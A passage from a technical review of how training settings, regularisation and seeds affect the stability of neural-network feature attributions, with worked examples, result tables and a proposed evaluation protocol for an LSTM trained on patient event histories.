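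Smoother scores might agree more just because they are smoother, so it matters whether they also highlight the correct positions. Tseng and colleagues penalised plain gradients during training but evaluated the models with Deep SHAP, so the improvement carried over to another attribution method. They also compared the attributions with separate laboratory data that locate binding sites more precisely. With the penalty, the share of importance inside these sites rose from 0.69 to 0.79 for the Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 profile models and from 0.24 to 0.30 for the K562 profile models. A motif-finding program also recovered two known Nanog motifs from the attributions that it had missed without the penalty. These results are good evidence that the penalised networks had learned more of the biology.

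For the K562 binary models, however, a combined measure of precision and recall for these sites fell from 0.235 to 0.229. The team explains that the binary models also rely on secondary motifs outside the marked sites, and that the penalty makes those motifs stand out more. They found known motifs outside the marked sites, which supports this explanation.

The penalty works because its assumption fits the data. It would be a poor choice for a task where a single base determines the outcome, and a worse one for a medical history, where a single diagnosis can matter more than everything around it.

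### Training explainers to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, assume nothing about which features matter. They train the model so that two attribution methods, the plain gradient $E_1$ and integrated gradients $E_2$, give similar scores:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\bigl[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr]$$

$s$ is the Spearman correlation and $p$ is the Pearson correlation. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but the loss has to fall as agreement increases.) The team uses both correlations because either can be high when the other is low.

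The team tested this on small feed-forward networks and three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California Housing, the gradient and integrated gradients ordered 87% of feature pairs the same way after normal training and 96% after training for agreement. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was part of the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. The accuracies below are for $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.75$.

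| Dataset | Linear model (%) | Normal training (%) | Training for agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

The loss of 1.7 points on California Housing is half of the network's advantage over a linear model. That comparison is relevant because training for agreement also made the networks more nearly linear. If the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along the path from the baseline, the function can't curve much along that path.

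Weight decay also made the networks more linear, but it hardly improved agreement between the explainers. Greater linearity is apparently not enough to make them agree, at least over the range of weight decay that the team tried. On Electricity, the strongest weight decay also reduced accuracy to 76.9%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the explanations were still informative by adding as many random features as there were real ones and counting how often at least one of them reached the top five. They conclude that training for agreement doesn't corrupt the explanations. Across six attribution methods and three datasets, random features reached the top five less often after this training in 12 of the 18 comparisons, more often in five and equally often in one. All five increases were on California Housing, where accuracy also fell most. On that dataset, the share of SHAP explanations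 with a random feature in the top five rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, even though the explainers agreed more.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured agreement between methods on the same model, not between retrained models. In the linear two-token models, for example, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP all return a model's weights as the scores when the baseline is zeros. An analyst who had trained only one of the two models would see the methods agree perfectly and have no sign that another seed would have reversed the ranking.

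## Learning rate, batch size, training length and initialisation

When many sets of weights fit the data equally well, the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and starting weights help determine which set training ends with. Unlike weight decay and attribution penalties, these settings do not change the loss that training minimises.

### A penalty hidden in the step size

Gradient descent with very small steps follows a smooth path downhill. With larger steps it leaves that path, because the gradient changes along the way while the step keeps its direction. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that descent with step size $h$ stays closer to the smooth path of a different loss:

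$$\widetilde E(\theta)=E(\theta)+\frac h4\,\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The extra term penalises regions where the loss is steep. We can check the formula with $E=\tfrac12\theta^2$, starting at $\theta=1$ with $h=0.1$. One step leads to 0.9. In the same time, the smooth path of the original loss reaches 0.9048, while that of the modified loss, $0.525\,\theta^2$, reaches 0.9003.

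The penalty is zero wherever the loss gradient is zero, so the two losses have the same perfect fits. However, the penalty changes the path that training takes, which can lead to a different perfect fit. Barrett and Dherin demonstrate this with the model $f=abx$ and a single training example, which the model fits whenever $ab=y/x$. Larger steps led to solutions with smaller weights. The gradient of this model with respect to its input is $ab$, which is the same for every perfect fit, so the attribution does not change.

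The step size can affect attributions only if at least two inputs can share the credit. The earlier two-token example meets this condition, but the step size still has no effect there because the penalty depends only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose instead that each token has two weights that are multiplied together, like an embedding and an output layer. When both tokens are present, the model outputs $u_Av_A+u_Bv_B$ and the target is 2. The loss is half the squared error. Token A's weights $(u_A, v_A)$ start at (2, 0), and token B's weights $(u_B, v_B)$ start at (0.8, 0.8).

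| Step size | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.976 | 1.024 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.985 | 1.015 | B |
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 0.995 | A |
| 0.25 | 1.028 | 0.972 | A |

All four runs fit the target exactly, and gradient times input returns these contributions as scores. The penalty is $\tfrac h2$ times the sum of the squared weights times the loss, so it favours small weights. A's starting weights are unequal, and larger steps even them out more, which raises their product. The effect is small, moving each contribution by about 0.05, compared with 0.8 when the seed changed in the earlier example.

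Barrett and Dherin's result holds for full-batch descent, a smooth loss and a moderate step size. For a step on a single batch, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the same penalty term, computed from the gradient of that batch. This suggests that smaller batches mean a stronger penalty on average. For example, if two records have gradients of 3 and −1, the full-batch gradient is 1 and its square is 1, but with batches of one record the squared gradient averages 5.

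Most current sequence models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which the $h/4$ formula doesn't cover. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis to Adam and RMSProp, another optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient.

Barrett and Dherin also trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Higher rates led to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, and to higher test accuracy. This complicates any comparison of attributions, because models trained at very different learning rates may also differ in accuracy.

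### From flat minima to smooth functions

Flatness concerns changes to the weights, while attributions concern changes to the input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect the two through the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. Let $d$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the product $W_1x$. Then

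$$\nabla_{W_1}f=d\,x^{T},\qquad \nabla_xf=W_1^{T}d,\qquad \lVert\nabla_xf\rVert\le\frac{\lVert W_1\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_{W_1}f\rVert$$

If $W_1$ has norm 2, the input has norm 5 and the gradient with respect to $W_1$ has norm 2.5, the norm of the input gradient is at most 1. In a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared error, the average squared weight gradient equals a standard measure of how sharply the loss curves. A flat minimum therefore limits the input gradients at the training examples, as long as $W_1$ is not too large and the inputs are not too small.

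The learning rate matters because stochastic gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its steps. For the minima where it can settle, Ma and Ying derive a bound on the root mean square of the input gradients:

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla_xf(x_i)\rVert^2}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert W_1\rVert}{\min_i\lVert x_i\rVert}\sqrt{\frac{2w}{\eta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $w$ the number of weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowers the bound by a factor of 3.2. Batch size cancels out of this version and appears only in the bounds on higher moments, which give more weight to occasional very large gradients. Making the batch 16 times as large doubles the bound on the next moment.

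The bound is very loose. For an LSTM layer with 220,000 weights and a learning rate of 0.01, the square root alone is about 6,600. Ma and Ying's experiments are more persuasive. In a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients. High learning rates and small batches tended to make both gradients small.

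Ma and Ying count recurrent networks and transformers among the models they cover, but their derivation of the inequality treats every entry of $W_1$ as a separate weight, whereas an LSTM applies the same weights at every position. If a word occurs twice and raises the output at one position but lowers it equally at the other, the two contributions to the gradient of the shared weights cancel, while the input gradients at both positions remain large.

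The bound limits the size of the plain gradient at the training examples, with an extension to their neighbourhood, and only for networks with zero training loss. Early stopping often ends training before that point. Even where the bound applies, it doesn't cover SHAP or LRP, because SHAP replaces whole events, a much larger change than a gradient describes, and LRP depends on how the weights are arranged inside the network as well as on the function they compute. The size of a gradient also doesn't determine the ranking. The two linear models with weights (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) have input gradients of the same length, 1.52, but opposite top tokens.

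### Can a classifier tell two models' explanations apart?

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained identical architectures, changing either the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. They did not vary the learning rate or batch size. They used MNIST and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs).

For each pair of retrained models, they computed SHAP scores for the same images and trained a logistic regression to tell which model each set of scores came from. If $M$ is the accuracy of this classifier, the consistency of the pair is

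$$C=1-2\,\lvert M-0.5\rvert$$

Guessing gives $M=0.5$ and a consistency of 1, while an accuracy of 97.5% gives a consistency of 0.05. The table shows averages over pairs of models.

| Model | Data | Accuracy on the task (%) | Consistency of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | 94.1 | 0.94 |
| Convolutional network, two layers | MNIST | 99.0 | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 99.4 | 0 |
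| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | 99.1 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | Chest X-rays | 80.8 | 0.34 |

Consistency was about 33% for the chest X-ray network and below 7% for all the ordinary MNIST networks, although the abstract describes the 33% as an average. The support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, was far more consistent, probably because its training problem has a single best solution.

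All three training changes had similar effects on the consistency of attributions. For the two-layer convolutional network, consistency was 0.05 with a new data order, 0.06 with a new seed and 0.09 with a new dropout rate. Watson and colleagues conclude that deep networks are sensitive to all training hyperparameters, but three settings are too few to establish that. There is also no evidence in these figures that a new dropout rate matters more than a new seed.

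Their measure also differs from stability in the usual sense because it detects systematic differences of any size. If one model's score for a certain pixel is always 0.01 higher than the other's, and the scores otherwise barely vary, a classifier can separate the two models' scores perfectly. Consistency is then 0, although the rankings may be identical. The measure can also miss large disagreements. If chance decides, for each patient, which model gives two features the scores (1, 0) and which gives them (0, 1), the models disagree about every patient. The classifier can only guess, however, so consistency is 1.

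The maps themselves are more informative. On the X-rays, they differed both in clinically important areas, such as the heart and lungs, and in the background. Watson and colleagues also compared MNIST networks trained with different seeds and found that the final layers were similar but the convolutional layers were not. This fits the pattern of networks making matching predictions but producing different explanations, since attributions depend on every layer.

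### Batch size, data split and optimiser

In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units to recognise cyberattacks in a table of network connections, each described by 77 features. They increased the batch size from 256 to 512, changed the split between training and test data from 85/15 to 75/25, and replaced the optimiser RMSprop with Adam.

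The top SHAP features changed each time, while the standard performance measures differed by at most 0.1%. When the team made all three changes at once, only one top feature was the same as in the run that changed the optimiser alone. They conclude that this discredits feature-based explanations.

The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because two runs with the original settings and different seeds also had substantially different top features. Measuring how much of the change came from the batch size would require several seeds for each setting. Training length also changed, because doubling the batch size for the same five epochs cut the number of updates from about 11,200 to 5,600.

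The models may not have been equivalent, either. Attacks make up 99.4% of the connections, so a model that always predicts an attack is 99.4% accurate. In another test from the same study, a network with 99.8% accuracy misclassified 131 of 635 harmless connections as attacks. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for this imbalance, differed by up to 2% between the settings.

The data also make unstable rankings likely, because 30 of the 77 features have a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, and credit can easily shift between correlated features. On a second dataset, from a 5G network, the same feature ranked first for both seeds shown. Subasi and colleagues report the effect of changed settings only for the first dataset.

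*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) examines how the explanation of a given input would differ if only one training setting changed. Testing batch size this way requires training models with several seeds at each batch size, all for the same number of updates. Evidence of an effect would require attributions to differ more between batch sizes than between seeds.

### The learning rate or stopping point alone

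Few published experiments vary only the learning rate or the stopping point of a sequence model and then compare its feature attributions. The medical-claims study by Cheong and colleagues came close, but its two LSTMs differed in both embedding length and learning rate.

The closest test of learning rate uses images. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a low and a high learning rate, with ten seeds. It compared attribution maps only on test images that more than 75% of the high-rate models and fewer than 25% of the low-rate models classified correctly. The maps may help explain why high learning rates did better on those images, but they can't show whether attributions also change when both models are right.

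*Visual Reasoning of Feature Attribution with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) tracked attention weights, used as attributions, while training an LSTM to predict which of 2,584 customers would leave, based on about 31,000 events. At the start of training, almost all event patterns had low attention. As training went on, the network gave high attention to more of the patterns that distinguished customers who left from those who stayed.

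This shows attributions forming while the model is still learning, as expected. Testing the effect of the stopping point would require comparing epochs with equal accuracy, but this dataset is too small for a reliable comparison. With about 260 test customers and an accuracy of 78%, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so epochs with the same measured accuracy could differ considerably in true accuracy. In theory, the stopping point can affect attributions even after the model fits the data almost perfectly, as it did in the two-token example with weight decay.

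Researchers have isolated these settings more carefully in training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of the elements of an input. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) varied only the learning rate and found that higher rates made the scores less accurate. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), rankings of the same training data had almost no correlation (−0.01 to 0.09) when only the batch size, the optimiser or a damping constant changed. Correlations were similarly low when the seed changed (0.00 to 0.08). These results don't carry over to feature attribution, because a score for a training example describes the training run itself.

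### Starting weights and stray gradients in DNA models

Sequence models provide direct evidence on initialisation. A DNA model usually receives each base as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the base present and 0 for the others, so the numbers always add up to 1. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that the data therefore do not constrain how the network behaves when the sum is not 1. However, the gradient also measures how the output changes as the sum moves away from 1.

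Suppose someone adds the term $c\,(x_A+x_C+x_G+x_T-1)$ to a network's output. The term is zero for every real sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four gradients at that position rise by $c$. The correction is to subtract their mean:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a}=G_{l,a}-\frac14\sum_{b}G_{l,b}$$

where $l$ is the position, $a$ is the base and $b$ runs over all four bases. Take two networks that differ only by such a term, with $c=0.9$:

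| Gradient at one position | A | C | G | T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Network 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Either network, corrected | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the sequence has a T at this position, gradient times input gives 0.8 for the first network and −0.1 for the second. After the correction, it gives 0.2 for both. The correction is one line of Python: `attr_map - np.mean(attr_map, axis=2, keepdims=True)`.

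Majdandzic and colleagues report that larger random starting weights increase the stray gradients in networks trained on synthetic and real data. A linear model suggests why. Adding a constant to the four weights at one position and subtracting it from the four weights at another leaves every prediction unchanged, so plain gradient descent never alters this part of the weights, as with the difference between the two tokens' weights in the earlier example. Doubling the starting weights therefore doubles the stray component left after training. Weight decay would shrink it, but the team's convolutional networks used a decay strength of only 0.000001.

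To see how common the problem is, the team measured the angle between each gradient and the directions that keep the sum at 1. The angle is 75° for network 1 in the table. In convolutional networks trained on synthetic DNA, 5–15% of positions in a sequence had an angle above 60°, and 20–40% had one above 30°. The results for real protein-binding data were similar.

The synthetic sequences were 200 bases long and contained known motifs, so the team could check the attributions against the truth. They trained each of four convolutional networks from 50 different initialisations. The correction consistently improved the match with the true motifs for plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients. For the real protein-binding data, where the truth is unknown, they compared each network's attribution map with the average over 50 networks with different starting weights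 and slightly different widths. By this measure too, the correction improved attributions at positions with large angles.

The evidence from larger published DNA models is weaker because it consists mainly of example sequences, some of which the team selected for large angles and clear improvement. *Position* (2026) argues that genomic research needs to move beyond such anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods. Still, the correction adds almost no computation, and the team rarely saw it make a map look worse. However, corrected integrated gradients scores no longer add up to the change in output from the baseline.

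Methods that only compare outputs for valid sequences, for example by replacing one base with another, don't need the correction. Kernel SHAP doesn't need it either if it replaces whole bases with those of real background sequences. For models of words or diagnosis codes, the equivalent would be to subtract the average embedding of the vocabulary from a token's embedding before multiplying by the gradient. Majdandzic and colleagues expect the correction to work for RNA and proteins, but they tested it only on DNA.

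The correction removes only the differences that arise outside valid sequences. If two retrained networks rely on different motifs, their corrected maps will still differ.

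## Tuning and reporting practices that improve attributions

No single training setting guarantees that retrained networks will rely on the same inputs, so several teams have changed how they choose models, combine them and set up the explainer. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on DNA, short texts and tables, and little comes from long event histories.

### Tuning for accuracy and agreement together

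Tuning normally searches for the settings with the lowest validation error. In *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025) add a second objective, the agreement between integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP on the trained network. For each method, they rank the features by their average score over the validation data. The agreement $A$ is the mean Spearman correlation between these rankings over the three pairs of methods.

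They combined $A$ with the mean squared error $E$ in two ways. One search gave both objectives equal weight. The other maximised a desirability score:

$$D=\sqrt{d_E\,d_A},\qquad d_E=\frac{0.7-E}{0.6},\qquad d_A=\frac{A-0.5}{0.5}$$

where $d_E$ and $d_A$ can't go below 0 or above 1. A network with an error of 0.269 and an agreement of 0.524 gets a score of 0.19. Raising the agreement to 0.984 at almost the same error brings the score to 0.84.

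The team tuned the width, training length, batch size, dropout, learning rate, activation and optimiser of a feed-forward network on California Housing, a table with eight features per record. The search started with 20 combinations of settings spread over the whole range. A statistical model then predicted the objective for untried combinations, and the program trained a network with the most promising one and used the result to update the predictions. The search was limited to 60 evaluations, and the team evaluated each combination twice to reduce the effect of chance.

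| | Tuned for error only | Equal weights | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, validation data | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Agreement, test data | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Error, validation data | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Error, test data | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.346 |
| Units in first layer | 256 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Epochs | 512 | 64 | 128 |

Tuning for agreement seems to raise error very little on the validation data, but on the test data the two networks tuned this way have errors 30–35% higher than the other one. Each search produced a single network, so some of this gap may be due to chance. The agreement measure is also unstable, since it rose from 0.52 to 0.83 for the same network when only the data changed.

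Averaging before ranking also hides disagreement about individual cases. If one method gives a feature scores of 1 and −1 for two houses and another gives −1 and 1, both averages are 0 even though the methods contradict each other about each house. Anyone who wants to explain single predictions should compute the agreement for each input and then average the results.

A search can also raise agreement by selecting a simpler function. With a baseline of zeros, all three methods give identical scores for a linear model, even if it fits the data badly. The team also trained 100 networks with settings spread over the search space. Every network with an error above 0.5 had an agreement of at least 0.75, while the most accurate network, with an error of about 0.2, had an agreement of only about 0.35. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to increase agreement on the same dataset, random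 features ranked among SHAP's top five more often.

Attribution methods that share a flaw can give the same wrong answer. All three methods in this experiment used the same baseline, which after standardisation represents an average record. A clinical model with the same set-up might predict a low risk because a patient's potassium is normal. If the value is exactly average, replacing it with the baseline changes nothing, so all three methods give potassium a score of zero. A doctor may then wrongly conclude that the model does not use it.

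Disagreement between attribution methods isn't always a fault. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ differently, and both divisions are defensible. A search that penalises such differences favours models that don't use interactions, and in medicine those interactions may be real. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein stress that their measure doesn't assess whether an explanation is correct. It seems safer to treat low agreement as a reason to investigate than to make high agreement a goal of training.

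### Choosing among accurate models

A classifier can be almost perfect and still have attributions that are nearly unreadable. In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on simulated DNA containing the binding motifs of two proteins, then scored five sequences with integrated gradients, Deep SHAP and single-base mutations. The scores were so noisy that the motifs were hard to locate, and the methods disagreed about the sign at the true motifs. The example covers only one network and five sequences, and the researchers were arguing for their own architecture. But it shows why a team with many accurate models might want a second criterion for choosing among them.

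In 2022, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, proposed a criterion that doesn't require knowing the true motifs. A real motif should recur in the attributions of many sequences, whereas noise should not. Their procedure first discards every model below an accuracy threshold. For each remaining model, it keeps the highest-scoring 10% of positions in each test sequence and counts the six-base strings found there. The consistency score compares the share $p(s)$ of each string in these regions with its share $q(s)$ in all the sequences:

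$$\text{KL}=\sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The score is zero if the highlighted regions resemble any other stretch of DNA and rises when a few strings dominate them. A second score measures how tightly the attributions, averaged over three neighbouring positions, cluster into a few recurring patterns.

They tested both scores on synthetic sequences of 200 bases. Of 390 convolutional networks, 327 reached an AUROC of at least 0.97. They knew where the motifs were, so they could also compute a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average score at the true motifs divided by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. The table shows averages for five groups of networks, which differ in training method, first-layer activation and batch normalisation (a rescaling of the signals inside the network).

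| Training | First-layer activation | Batch normalisation | AUROC | String score | Cluster score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to inputs | Exponential | Yes | 0.981 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 2.98 |
| Standard | Exponential | Yes | 0.974 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 2.45 |
| Standard | Rectifier | Yes | 0.981 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| Standard | Rectifier | No | 0.974 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
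| Adversarial | Rectifier | No | 0.973 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The signal-to-noise ratio varies more than sixfold while the AUROC barely changes, so choosing the right network can help a lot. How much the two scores help with that choice depends on which networks are being compared. Across all 26 groups in the published results, the rank correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.40 for the string score and 0.78 for the cluster score. Most of the cluster score's correlation comes from the difference between exponential activations and rectifiers. Among the 13 groups with rectifiers, the cluster score has no correlation with the ratio (0.01), while the string score reaches 0.72. Among the exponential groups the figures are 0.45 and 0.14. These are correlations between group averages, so they are only a rough guide to single networks, and I would not trust either score without first testing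 it on data with known motifs.

On real data, choosing a model involves a trade-off between accuracy and cluster score. The team applied both scores to 26 existing models that predict how accessible DNA is in human cells. The most accurate model, with a correlation of 0.69 between predictions and measurements, had a cluster score of 0.26. A model with twice that cluster score reached a correlation of only 0.60. The two scores can also conflict. One model had the lowest string score but the second-highest cluster score. The correct attributions for these sequences are unknown, so the team judged the attribution maps by eye.

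A model can score highly even if the pattern it highlights doesn't matter. Suppose a team adapts the string score to medical events by counting event types instead of strings. Informative events make up 10% of all events, and a good model fills 80% of the highlighted positions with them. If the proportions of event types within the informative and uninformative groups stay the same, its score is $0.8\ln 8+0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)=1.36$. A bad model that always highlights foot pain, which makes up 6% of events, scores $\ln(1/0.06)=2.81$. Relatedly, Majdandzic and colleagues point out that a model that learns a few features well can outscore one that learns a broader set.

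Their "consistency" also differs from stability, because it compares one model's attributions across many inputs. Two retrained networks could each highlight one motif very consistently, even if the motif differs between them.

Reviews published in 2026 suggest that few genomics teams check attributions this carefully. *Position* used a language model to extract the methods of 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025, with 100 of the results checked by hand. It found that 86% of the papers used a single attribution method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and most reported only one to three successful examples.

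The same researchers then applied five methods to three large DNA models. The average rank correlation between any two methods stayed below 0.4. For the 20 highest-scored positions, the best pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494, which means they shared about 13 positions, not fewer than half as the paper says. More worryingly, all five methods mostly missed the known binding sites for two of the five proteins studied, a problem that adding more methods would not have solved.

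Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, ask for shared benchmarks and for evaluations that include a model's sensitivity to its training settings. They also warn that a misleading attribution may come from a model that generalises poorly rather than from the attribution method. None of the seven guidelines in *Position* calls for retraining the model with other seeds, which seems a serious omission.

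### Averaging weights during training

Instead of choosing among models, a team can try to make them more alike. Madhyastha and Jain keep a running average of the weights during training. After each batch, the program updates the average:

$$\bar w\;\leftarrow\;\bar w+\frac{w-\bar w}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of weight vectors already in the average. At the end of each epoch, the average replaces the current weights, and training continues from there. A variant updates the average only when the weights have moved further than usual. Either way, the cost is one extra copy of the weights and a little arithmetic.

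The abstract reports a 72% reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy across ten seeds, not the standard deviation of attributions. That figure is for the convolutional text classifiers. For the LSTMs, the reduction calculated from the published figures is about 55%. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, but on the diabetes records the convolutional networks' accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

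Attributions became more similar too. In one comparison of convolutional networks, the relative entropy between the attention weights of different seeds fell by about 60%. Plots for gradients and LIME also show less disagreement about the top 20% of words. Part of this drop in entropy could occur because averaging makes attention more even, which would make any two models look more alike by this measure, whichever words they favour. The greater agreement on top words is harder to explain this way.

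Averaging the weights within one training run can remove the noise of individual batches, but it would not have helped in the two-token example. Plain gradient descent never changes the difference between the two weights in that example, so the average keeps the difference they started with, and two seeds that disagreed about the top token still disagree.

### Averaging attributions over retrained models

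Averaging the attributions of several retrained models does reduce the effect of the starting weights. If the attributions of any two models have a correlation of $r$ and all have the same spread, the average over $k$ models has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the expected correlation between the average and a second average over $k$ newly trained models. With $r=0.5$ and $k=5$, it is $2.5/3=0.83$. The bottom two rows of the table use the correlations that Bogaert and colleagues found between 100 equivalent CamemBERT models on two news texts.

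| Correlation $r$ between two models | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ | Models needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 9 |
| 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 15 |
| 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 61 |

Five models are enough for some inputs but far too few for others, so a team should estimate $r$ on its own data before deciding how many to train.

The average describes the group of models, not the one the hospital uses. If the deployed model is one of the $k$, its correlation with the average is $\sqrt{(1+(k-1)r)/k}$. For $r=0.5$, this is 0.77 with five models and 0.72 with twenty. Training more models makes the average more reliable but a slightly worse description of the deployed model.

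A team can deploy all $k$ models and average their predictions. The averaged Shapley values are then exactly those of the deployed system, provided that SHAP uses the same background data for every model and explains the same quantity that the team averages. They do not match if the system averages probabilities but SHAP explains log-odds. This approach requires running all $k$ models for every prediction.

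Averages can also hide a split between models, as with those where some relied on the diagnosis and others on the drug. Reporting how often each event ranks in the top three makes such a split easier to notice.

### Tuning the explainer

Attributions also depend on choices unrelated to training. For SHAP, the main one is the size of the background set. A sensible procedure is to fix the trained model, repeat SHAP with several random backgrounds, and double the number of rows until the top three features rarely change. Earlier runs can still be used, because exact Shapley values for a background set are the average of the values for its individual rows. Averaging 16 runs with 100 different rows each therefore gives the same result as one run with all 1,600. Kernel SHAP adds its own sampling error, which averaging also reduces.

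The choice of baseline or smoothing can matter as much. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (2020) reports that new baselines and curved paths improved the detection of relevant features in handwritten digits and in models of RNA splicing. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained feed-forward networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants. Adding SmoothGrad generally improved integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which they could measure because they had included artificial variants with known effects in the data.

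For LRP, the team has to choose a rule for each kind of layer and a value for $\epsilon$. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues, 2022) used point mutations to compare seven attribution methods on models that predict where a cell starts translating a gene into protein, and found LRP the most suitable. The paper also notes that LRP identified two features that biologists already knew to be important. This is encouraging but a poor reason to choose LRP, since a network may not have learned either feature.

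The main danger of tuning an explainer is choosing the settings that confirm what the analyst expects. Suppose a doctor expects an infarction to matter, but the model ignores it. If the infarction lands among the top three of 30 events by chance in 10% of settings, an analyst who tries three LRP rules with four values of $\epsilon$ has a $1-0.9^{12}=72\%$ chance of finding at least one setting that confirms the expectation, assuming the settings give independent results. Similar settings give similar scores, so the true chance is lower, but the analyst would still be reporting a choice of settings as if it were a finding about the model. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the settings on data with known answers and then keeping them fixed. They should fix the output to be explained in the same way. Nagai and colleagues note that when a DNA model predicts a whole profile, the method used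 to reduce it to one number can strongly affect the attributions.

### A protocol for an LSTM on event data

The following procedure combines these practices for a team that wants to predict a complication from histories of up to 30 events. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers in the example are invented.

The team starts by making a copy of its records and inserting artificial event codes at random positions, about as often as real codes occur. It then changes some outcomes to match. To make a code raise the risk, for instance, it can turn 20% of the good outcomes among patients with that code into bad ones, which raises a risk of 10% to 28%. The planted codes should cover different kinds of effect:

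| Planted codes | Effect | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raises the risk | Whether the explainer finds a simple effect |
| B and C | Raise the risk only together | Interactions |
| D and E | E raises the risk only if D came before it | Order, and events that act through a gate |
| F and G | Always occur together and raise the risk | Credit that moves between seeds |
| H to M | None | False alarms |

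Reynolds and Pan used a similar mix for genetic variants, including effects that depend on two variants at once. Planted signals may be easier to find than real ones, however, and *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* warns that synthetic data don't necessarily represent the real task. Keeping the planted effects about as strong as known risk factors makes the test fairer, but doesn't remove the problem.

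Next, the team trains LSTMs with hidden sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64, using five seeds for each size on both the original and the planted data. The learning rate, weight decay and number of updates stay fixed, so size is the only difference apart from the seed. Testing several sizes matters because the most accurate one may not be the easiest to explain. In *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (2019), Koo, Qian and colleagues found that deeper networks generalised better on synthetic DNA, but attribution methods recovered less interpretable patterns from them.

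The team then uses the planted data to choose the explainer. It compares LRP rules and background sizes by how well the explainer identifies codes A to G without ranking H to M highly. For D and E, the team should also swap the two codes and check that the predicted risk changes. If the risk stays the same, the model has not learned the order, so missing it is not an error in the explainer. After this, the team keeps the explainer's settings fixed.

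To choose a size, the team applies three rules that it wrote down in advance:

1. Drop any size whose mean AUC on the original validation data is more than 0.005 below the best.
2. Of the rest, drop any size whose overlap with the planted codes is more than 0.03 below the best.
3. Choose the size with the highest correlation between seeds, or the smaller one if the difference is within the margin of error.

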